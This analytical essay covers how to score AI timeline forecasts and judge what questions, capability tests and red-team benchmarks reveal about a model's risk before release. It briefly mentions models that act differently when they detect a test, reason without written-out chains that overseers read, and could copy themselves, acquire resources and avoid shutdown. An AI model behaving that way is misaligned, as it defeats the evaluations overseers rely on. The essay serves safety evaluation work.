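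A forecast made in October 2029 that the capability will arrive in January 2030 is exactly right, but the safeguard would then be ready nine months late, and the delay would cost an extra $171 million. This forecast is therefore worth much less than the one that was two years too early.

Symmetric measures can also mislead in the other direction. If the only protection is to keep a product off the market for $15 million a month, acting on the early forecast wastes $360 million and acting on the late one loses $60 million. With these dates, the two errors cost the same when the monthly cost of protection is a third of the monthly loss. Symmetric measures also exaggerate differences between very late forecasts. Forecasts of 2045 and 2055 would both leave the company waiting until 2030, at the same $228 million expense.

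The company can find the best time to start by comparing what it would save and lose from another month's delay. Delay saves $1 million if the capability still hasn't arrived when the safeguard would have been ready, and costs a net $19 million if it has. The company should therefore start once the chance of arrival within the next 12 months exceeds 5%, the cost-loss ratio. To apply this rule, it needs the forecaster's 5% quantile, which might be 2028 for a forecaster whose median is 2035. The quantile score for 5% penalizes a forecast that is a month too late 19 times as much as one that is a month too early, which matches the ratio of the company's losses.

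### How forecasters have done so far

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
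| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were closer on all four outcomes, but that is a small sample, and the Olympiad question settled early only because AI did so well. The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about $4 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

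Later forecasts come from a panel that the Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes its purpose as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which drew answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. In 2026, top forecasters put the chance for that year at 5%. A few months later, in November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. One event that was given a 5% chance is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but it is consistent with the tournament's record.

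Several of the panel's questions use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about 12 hours at 50% but 70 minutes at 80%. Whether AI could "do eight-hour tasks" that month depends on which success rate the question uses.

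In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to both year-end medians.

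Cotra (2026) describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was too low and guessed more than 100 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update put recent models at about a working week and found that the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is near the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her March guess, though METR had by then added longer tasks.

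The forecast that missed its date by the most was about reasoning that a model does without writing it down. Using data up to April 2026, researchers estimated that models would be able to do 30-minute tasks this way by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached about that level in 2026. A company that relied on reading its models' reasoning, and planned to have another method ready by 2030, would have been about four years late.

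Other forecasts have been too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research within about two years. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, and a reader replied that the scenario's faster curve required four hours by the end of the year. The same month, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) noted that very fast progress might already have brought a 50% horizon of eight hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

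These forecasts look far off in horizon length, but they missed the dates by only months. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 66 minutes, roughly a quarter of the faster curve's value. But the Mythos preview reached three hours by May, so the curve was probably only about half a year too early. Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of eight hours, also about half a year later than in the fast scenario. Such forecasts would have been very useful for a safeguard that takes a year to build and costs little to run.

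By November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. In 15 months, the scenario had gone from being judged too fast to being judged too slow. The two judgments used different measures, benchmark results in 2025 and the speed of AI research in 2026, so this isn't a clean reversal like Omar and Penny's. It is still a reason not to rank timelines on a year or two of results.

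The arrival dates themselves are uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of METR's November update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that large would move an arrival date by about four months. An evaluator shouldn't rank forecasters on differences smaller than that.

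### Scoring timelines that run into the 2030s

Most timelines extend far beyond any cutoff available today. The panel's spring 2026 survey asked when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. With a cutoff in December 2026, all three answers count as "after December 2026", so they get the same quantile score as one another whether or not the capability has arrived by then.

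Full probabilities reveal slightly more. Suppose three forecasters gave their views at the end of 2024 on a capability that still hasn't arrived at the end of 2026, and that their probabilities rose evenly over those two years:

| | Chance by end of 2026 | Median | CRPS up to end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster J | 10% | 2032 | 2.4 days |
| Forecaster K | 2% | 2038 | 0.1 days |
| Forecaster M | 10% | 2060 | 2.4 days |

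K is only slightly ahead. K gave a 98% chance to what happened and J gave 90%, so the evidence favours K by a factor of 1.09. J and M have identical scores, although their medians are 28 years apart, because they differ only about dates that the score doesn't cover. A forecaster who had given a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 would score 88 days, so even with the cutoff, the score penalises confidence in a very early arrival.

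An arrival would be more informative. If the capability had arrived at the end of 2025, J would have scored 313 days and K 354. Many failures to arrive could also be good evidence for K, with a factor of about 13 for 30 independent capabilities. But AI capabilities tend to arrive together, so 30 questions about them contain much less evidence than 30 independent ones would.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive may take decades to score. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that does better than about nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these medians gives a rough overall chance of 20%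 by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the overall median is later than the headline date of 2050. The experts' mean date is undefined because a fifth of the probability has no date.

The Institute's summary gives the dates for 25%, 50% and 75%. The company with the 12-month safeguard would need the date for 5%, which evaluators could also check soonest.

Another approach is to trust whoever did best on near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found panellists far apart on benchmarks for 2030, and the institute's staff hope to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics. The 2022 tournament offers little support for this approach so far, because participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Near-term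 accuracy may still predict accuracy about the 2030s, and the next group of questions, due in 2030, will be a better test.

### Whether early warnings are cheap

In the safeguard example, the early forecast wasted $24 million and the late one lost $228 million, which supports the argument from people who publish short timelines that being early costs little. But the example leaves out what the company's staff would otherwise have done. If building this safeguard in 2027 delayed an equally important one by a year, and the capability the delayed one guards against arrived on time, the early forecast would cost a further $228 million, making it worse than the late one.

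Early warnings also reduce trust. Suppose that each one makes managers 20 percentage points more likely to ignore the next warning, and that the next warning is right and worth $228 million. The lost trust then costs about $46 million, nearly twice the direct waste. The total cost of one early warning would be about $70 million, which is still less than the cost of a late one. After five early warnings, managers would be certain to ignore the next one. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how quickly AI executives or ministers actually lose trust.

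The public record gives some reason to be sceptical of capability forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four had failed, all because they expected too much too soon. One was that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and another was that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only successful prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. The sample is small and skewed, since the site picks the most prominent predictions and those with near deadlines settle first.

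Forecasters can protect trust by giving probabilities instead of deadlines. Someone who gave a 10% chance by 2028 isn't proven wrong if the capability hasn't arrived by then, and a company with a 5% threshold would still have been warned. The company can also reduce its dependence on forecasts by doing the design work now. The safeguard would then take only four months to finish, which would cut the maximum cost of a late forecast from $228 million to $76 million. This is worthwhile if the design work is cheap and won't be obsolete by the time the capability arrives.

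## Measuring whether an answer could change the decision

Scoring rules compare forecasters who answer the same questions, but they don't show which questions are worth asking. Decision theorists measure what an answer is worth by how much better someone could choose after hearing it:

value of information = expected utility when choosing after the answer − expected utility when choosing now

The first term is an average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, with the decision maker choosing the best action for each answer. The result is never negative, because the decision maker can always ignore the answer.

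The value of learning the answer is zero when every possible answer leads to the same action. Suppose a regulator's best choice is to require a safeguard, whatever the answer is. Any action's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each answer. No other action does better after any answer, so none does better on average, and requiring the safeguard is also the best choice now. The two terms in the formula are therefore equal.

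### The same answer at two thresholds

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss, so the cost-loss ratio α is 2%. The regulator puts the risk at 1%. Researchers offer to answer a question, and the answer has a 20% chance of raising this estimate to 3% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.5%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new estimates must average 1%, because if the regulator expected the answer to raise its estimate on average, it should raise the estimate now.

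Without the answer, the regulator does not require the safeguard and accepts an expected loss of $50 million. It makes the same choice if the answer lowers its risk estimate to 0.5%. If the answer raises the estimate to 3%, the expected loss is $150 million, so requiring the $100 million safeguard saves an expected $50 million. The answer has a 20% chance of raising the estimate to 3%, so it is worth $10 million, or 0.002L.

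Now suppose the safeguard costs $250 million, which makes α 5%. The regulator would not require it even at a risk of 3%, so the answer has no decision value, though it would change the regulator's beliefs as much as before.

Repeating the calculation for other users gives a value curve for the question:

| Cost-loss ratio | Best choice now | If the risk rises to 3% | If it falls to 0.5% | Value of the answer |
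|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Act | Act | Act | 0 |
| 0.75% | Act | Act | Do not act | 0.002L |
| 1% | Either | Act | Do not act | 0.004L |
| 2% | Do not act | Act | Do not act | 0.002L |
| 5% | Do not act | Do not act | Do not act | 0 |

For a question with two possible answers, a shortcut to its decision value is to multiply the probability of the answer that would change the action by the distance between the new estimate and the threshold, and then by L. At α = 2%, that is 20% × (3% − 2%) × L, or 0.002L.

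A closely related measure, relative economic value, divides the value of an answer by the value of knowing for certain whether the loss will happen. For the user with a ratio of 2%, that certainty would be worth 0.0098L. The answer is worth 0.002L, so its relative economic value is 20%.

Two questions can be valuable together even if neither is valuable alone. Suppose the regulator with the 5% threshold can ask a second question, just as informative as the first and independent of it once the outcome is known. There is a 4.2% chance that both answers are bad news, which would put the risk at 8.7%. The regulator would then act, so the pair is worth about 0.0015L. A regulator should therefore be careful about dropping a question because it has no value on its own.

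### Ranking questions by how far they move beliefs

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to rank questions about AI risk in a similar way. The researchers wanted to find the events in the next few decades that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with someone's current estimate and branches according to whether each event happens, with a new estimate at the end of each branch.

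The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewers asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the person's estimate. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions. A separate team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions with exact rules for settling them.

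Eight skilled forecasters first spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose a smaller set for them to consider for about 20 minutes per question, and added popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold for comparison. For each question, the forecasters estimated the probability of the event, P(C), and the probability of extinction if it happened, P(U|C). Together with their current estimate of the probability of extinction, P(U), these determine the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen.

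The study scores a question by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a current estimate p and a new estimate x, the divergence is:

KL(x‖p) = x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p))

This is the loss in logarithmic score that someone should expect from continuing to say p when the probability is really x. The researchers average it over the two answers:

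P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

McCaslin and colleagues then divide by the entropy of the final question, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is the forecaster's expected gain from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. The result is a percentage of that maximum. They call the measure "value of information", but it involves no actions or costs, so "informativeness" is a clearer name.

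In the regulator's example, using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.0132 if the risk rises to 3% and 0.00155 if it falls to 0.5%. The weighted average is 0.00387. The entropy of a 1% risk is 0.056, so the question scores 6.9% of the maximum.

That would have put it first in the study. The forecasters rated 13 of the interview questions in the longer surveys, and nine of those questions scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

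The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was whether, by 2050, AI systems will unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts will then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of it happening again. The highest-scoring popular question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Questions about AI-made films and chess scored practically zero.

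### How far to trust the ranking

The comparison favoured the interview questions because the interviewers had asked for events that bear on extinction, and most of the finalists had done well in an earlier round. Users of forecasting websites choose questions for many other reasons. McCaslin and colleagues accept that the result is unsurprising, but it does show that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is.

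The order of the individual questions is much less reliable. No two questions differed by a statistically significant amount, and the top two scores each depended heavily on a single forecaster. The second-highest-scoring question was whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of things such as bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030. It averaged 3.55%, but one of the eight forecasters scored it at 25%. Without that forecaster, the average would be about 0.5%.

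The same people also gave different answers at different times. The correlation between the quick scores and those from the main survey two months later was 0.03 for the 2030 questions, compared with 0.99 for the later questions. Every forecaster with quick scores had rated a question about revenue from deep learning at zero, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Rewording explains some of the changes, but a regulator shouldn't spend much money based on one round of scores.

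Informativeness also depends on who is asked. The eight forecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average. Eleven more worried experts, who put it at 17% on average, answered some of the same questions. The question they found most informative was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070, which scored 14.7% with them and 0.4% with the forecasters. The experts found questions about 2050 and 2070 much more informative than those about 2030, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide this decade.

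There is little evidence that people are good at conditional forecasts. Many of the forecasters at first contradicted themselves. For instance, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% can't also think that an event is 50% likely and would raise the risk to 5%, because those two numbers imply an overall risk of at least 2.5%.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* treats such contradictions as useful information. In its example, someone first puts a risk at 10%, then thinks through a related event and finds that their conditional estimates average 13%. This is a good way to improve a forecast, but the improvement comes from thinking about the question, not from learning the answer. If the threshold for acting is 12%, this person should act now. They should settle on a current estimate that agrees with the conditional ones before working out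 what the answer is worth.

### Converting informativeness into decision value

The informativeness score counts any change in belief. The regulator's question scores 6.9% both when α is 2% and the answer is worth $10 million, and when α is 5% and the answer is worth nothing.

The two measures are related all the same. Let v(α) be the value of the answer to a user with cost-loss ratio α, as a fraction of L. Then, with natural logarithms and before dividing by the entropy:

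informativeness = ∫ v(α) / (α(1 − α)) dα

This holds because the expected gain in logarithmic score is the expected saving at each threshold, integrated over all thresholds using that score's weights. In the example, v(α) is above zero only between 0.5% and 3%, and the weighted integral over that range is 0.00387, as before.

The informativeness score alone can't be converted back, because many different value curves have the same weighted total. But the forecasts behind it are enough to find the value at any threshold:

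v(α) = min(α, P(U)) − P(C) × min(α, P(U|C)) − P(not C) × min(α, P(U|not C))

The two measures can differ greatly, as they do for the forecaster who gave 25% to the question about people losing access to banks and elections. That person thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. At a threshold of 2%, the answer is worth 0.5% × (10% − 2%) × L, or 0.0004L. The regulator's question is worth five times as much at that threshold, although its informativeness score is only 6.9%. Part of this difference comes from dividing by the entropy. A person who already thinks the risk is tiny has little left to learn, so a small gain can be a large share of it.

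A user who is unsure of the threshold can average v(α) over a range. If the regulator knows only that its threshold is between 0.5% and 5%, and weights all values in that range equally, the answer is worth about 0.0011L on average. Averaging over a range keeps the main advantage of the informativeness score, that nobody has to name an exact cost-loss ratio, but leaves out thresholds that no one would use.

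Informativeness is still a sensible first filter when the decisions are unknown, as they are for most questions about extinction. A question whose answer would change nobody's beliefs has no value at any threshold, so a score of zero is enough to reject it. A high score only means the question could help someone. The final question also has to match the decision. For the company deciding whether to add a cyberattack filter, P(U) should be the risk of a major cyberattack within a year of release, and a question that is very informative about extinction may reveal little about that risk.

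### What sceptics and worried experts would learn by 2030

In a related study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked whether better questions could settle the argument over AI risk. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

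The sceptics and the concerned group barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates credited the recent response from policymakers and the public. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

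The participants then forecast dozens of "cruxes", events that might change their estimates, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Some widely discussed events were not useful as cruxes. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%, but neither would have changed their estimate of catastrophe whether or not it happened. The same was true of faster US economic growth.

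Each group's most informative question by 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their own estimate had halved. Neither question helps a government decide what evidence to collect, because neither specifies what would persuade the superforecasters or the researchers.

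According to the Forecasting Research Institute, at least half of the participants in each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative as an oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with one typical question for each group. For a sceptic at 1%, an event with a 20% chance would raise the risk to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%. For a concerned participant at 25%, an event with a 20% chance would lower the risk to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The study doesn't apply any decision thresholds, but these figures are enough to calculate what each answer is worth:

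| Threshold | Value to the sceptic | Value to the concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0047L | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0027L | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.0076L |
| 25% | 0 | 0.0376L |

At a threshold of 5%, the sceptic would not act and the concerned participant would, whatever the answers to their best questions. A policymaker with that threshold would do better to investigate which of them is right about the current risk than to wait for those answers.

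Some very alarming events also had low scores because the participants thought them so unlikely. The median sceptic gave only a 0.25% chance that AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags". Paying for research into whether they will happen may not be worthwhile, but a government would hear about them for free if they happened, and it can decide beforehand how to respond.

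The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 17% if the same incidents happened, compared with about 23% if they didn't. In a discussion of the conditional trees study, the Forecasting Research Institute explained that participants mostly expected such incidents to make leaders take the danger seriously. A regulator who read the lower figure as a reason to relax would remove the response the forecasters were counting on. The cost-loss rule depends on the risk if the regulator doesn't act, so the question should specify that condition explicitly.

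### Value of discrimination

The study also measured which answers would bring the two groups closer together. Its "value of discrimination" starts from how much two people disagree. If their estimates are p and q, the disagreement is:

KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term is what the person who says q would gain in expected logarithmic score by switching to p, if p is right. The second is what the person who says p would gain by switching to q, if q is right. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the question is answered, so it is positive for questions expected to reduce disagreement and negative for those expected to increase it.

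One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the middle pair, when the researchers ranked every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the forecasts were:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
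| Risk if the group finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The researchers took the geometric mean of the odds for 15% and 31.5%, which gives 22%. Using that figure, they expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point. The pair would move closer only if the group did not find the abilities, because the concerned participant would then worry less.

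Even this modest figure depends on taking the midpoint between the two participants' probabilities that the abilities will appear. The expected reduction in disagreement would be about 10% using the sceptic's 15%, and zero using the concerned participant's 31.5%, because people who forecast consistently don't expect their own estimates to fall on average. Most of the expected reduction therefore comes from assuming that the concerned participant's probability is too high.

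The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to find stronger questions and has invited readers to propose some. It also suggests that they may not exist, because if one answer could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Value of discrimination has the same limitation as informativeness, since narrowing the gap between two forecasts matters to a decision only if someone's forecast crosses the threshold for acting. The pair in the table disagree about what to do at any threshold between 0.2% and 22.9%. If the testers don't find the abilities, the two will agree not to act at thresholds between 19.4% and 22.9%, but they will still disagree at 5% or 10%.

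People can also agree on an action while their estimates differ widely. One sceptic in the project argued that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high. For someone who agrees, settling which estimate is right would not change the decision, but research into which safeguards work and what they cost still could.

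## Working out what a capability test proves and how much testing to buy

A capability test is one way to get evidence about a model's risk before release. Its hit rate and false alarm rate determine how much the result should change the estimate of that risk.

The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the test from the odds before it:

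posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. For a test with hit rate H and false alarm rate F, it is H/F when the test flags a model and (1 − H)/(1 − F) when it doesn't. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and a company put the risk at 10% beforehand:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Risk after the test |
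|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.8/0.1 = 8 | 47% |
| Clean | 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 | 2.4% |

In the earlier example of a safeguard that prevents 60% of the loss, the developer's threshold was 6.7% and the regulator's was 1.5%. At a risk of 10%, both would want the safeguard. After a clean result, the developer would leave it out but the regulator would still require it, so this test is worth nothing to the regulator. A second clean result, from an independent test with the same error rates, would lower the risk to 0.5% and change the regulator's decision too.

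### How strong a clean result has to be

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works backwards from the costs of the two errors to the evidence that a release requires. Let K be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of releasing it is pK and the expected cost of delaying is 1 − p, both measured in needless delays. Releasing is at least as good when p/(1 − p), the posterior odds, is no more than 1/K. A clean result therefore justifies a release when:

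likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(K × prior odds)

This is the cost-loss rule in another form. K is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, or (L − C)/C, which equals (1 − α)/α. A K of 100 means α is 1/101, or just under 1%. The regulator's threshold of 1.5% corresponds to a K of about 66, and the developer's 6.7% to 14.

With a K of 100 and even prior odds, a clean result needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. Whether a benchmark can supply that depends on how often a dangerous model would misbehave in it. Kaur compares a dangerous model, which gives harmful answers to a fraction p of the prompts, with an acceptable model that does so half as often. If p is 1%, a harmless answer has a probability of 99% from the dangerous model and 99.5% from the acceptable one, so each harmless answer multiplies the odds by about 0.995. After n harmless answers in a row, the likelihood ratio is:

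((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

It takes 915 prompts to bring this down to 0.01. The middle column below has Kaur's figures for even odds, and the last applies the same formula to a company that starts from a risk of 10%:

| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Prompts needed from even odds | Prompts needed from a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 478 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 4,813 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 48,156 |

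A company that already put the risk below α could release without any test.

Rare harms can still matter. A model that answers a million requests a day and does harm in 0.01% of them does harm 100 times a day. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that anyone can run. Under that limit, no clean benchmark can justify a release at even odds and a K of 100 once the harm rate falls below about 1 in 11,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for such harms and look for other evidence.

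Testers can also have the judge flag partial help as well as complete instructions. The judge will then find more failures, which may make the failure rate high enough to measure. But the testers then have to show that partial help is a good predictor of the harm they care about.

The figures also depend on what harm rate counts as acceptable. Kaur chose half the dangerous model's rate because safety reports most commonly claim a reduction of that size. In the 1% case, the company would need 459 prompts if an acceptable model never gave harmful answers, and about 4,560 if it gave them 90% as often as a dangerous one.

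### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

Most people would expect a single harmful answer to count for more than any number of harmless ones. Under Kaur's comparison, that is true only when harm is rare. The table gives likelihood ratios for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests:

| Harm rate of a dangerous model | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
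|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At a harm rate of 1%, a dangerous model would give about five harmful answers and an acceptable one between two and three, so a test with only one failure is evidence of safety, and a test with none is stronger evidence. At 0.1%, a test with no failures lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by less than a quarter, while a single failure raises them by half. The two results are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, at a harm rate of about 0.13%. With more prompts, that rate is lower.

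In this comparison, a failure can at most double the odds that the model is dangerous, because the dangerous model fails only twice as often as the acceptable one. A failure is much stronger evidence about whether the model can do something at all. Suppose a red team gets a model to produce a working attack, and its procedure would wrongly report such a success 1% of the time when the model lacks the ability. The finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by up to 100, while a clean benchmark result hardly changes them.

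Kaur warns against comparing the two kinds of likelihood ratio directly, since they bear on different questions. Which question matters depends on the release decision. The rate of bad advice matters for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad medical advice, but if a model might design a weapon for anyone who keeps trying, a single reproducible success may be enough to stop the release.

### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

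Red teams often report their attack success rate, the share of attempts that got something harmful out of the model. A high rate can make a test look powerful, but it is uninformative if the same attacks succeed equally often against acceptable models. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates for three red-team campaigns. The last column gives the number of clean campaigns needed at even odds and a K of 100:

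| Finds harm in a dangerous model | Finds harm in an acceptable model | Likelihood ratio of one clean campaign | Clean campaigns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 12 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | No number is enough |

One clean campaign of the first sort is as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. An acceptable model would pass three such campaigns in a row 73% of the time. The second sort is useless for clearing models, because an acceptable model would almost never pass 12 in a row. Making a test better at separating acceptable models from unacceptable ones therefore saves far more testing than adding prompts.

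These calculations count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts in it, each based on the answer to the last. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different expert or a different random seed.

To measure the hit rate, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The false alarm rate is harder to measure, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, any null result is weaker evidence.

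### What an audit of eight benchmarks found

Kaur applied the formulas to eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of getting through all of AdvBench without one harmful answer. Keeping that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. At a harm rate of 1%, it would take 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

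The suites do worse at comparing models. If a new model's harm rate is 0.5% and the old one's is 1%, their chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59%. A reliable comparison, with an 80% chance of detection, would need about 3,700 prompts per model.

This audit describes the suites' size more than their quality. The calculation uses only one fact about each suite, its number of prompts, and Kaur assumed the harm rates. One of the suites mostly measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

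All the figures assume independent trials, but trials in real benchmarks are seldom independent. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each request has 25 versions and the correlation among their results is 0.1, the prompts provide only 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. A test that would need 915 independent prompts then needs about 3,100.

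Companies rarely publish enough data to make this correction. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. A release decision should be based on the rate per response, because users receive single responses. Kaur looked at nine such documents from AI companies and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

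The prompts may also be unrepresentative. On one measure of similarity, the prompts in two leading benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts may still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies can profit from the view that cheap public benchmarks aren't enough. But the conclusions also support using benchmarks for common harms. The mathematics, whose core dates from 1983, is simple enough for readers to check the numbers themselves.

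### Tests as lower bounds on capability

In an older model of testing, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, 2024) place AI models on a scale of danger from 0 to 10. They estimate an AI model's danger from the most dangerous thing testers have seen it do. They assume there are no false alarms, so the estimate is a lower bound on the AI model's actual danger.

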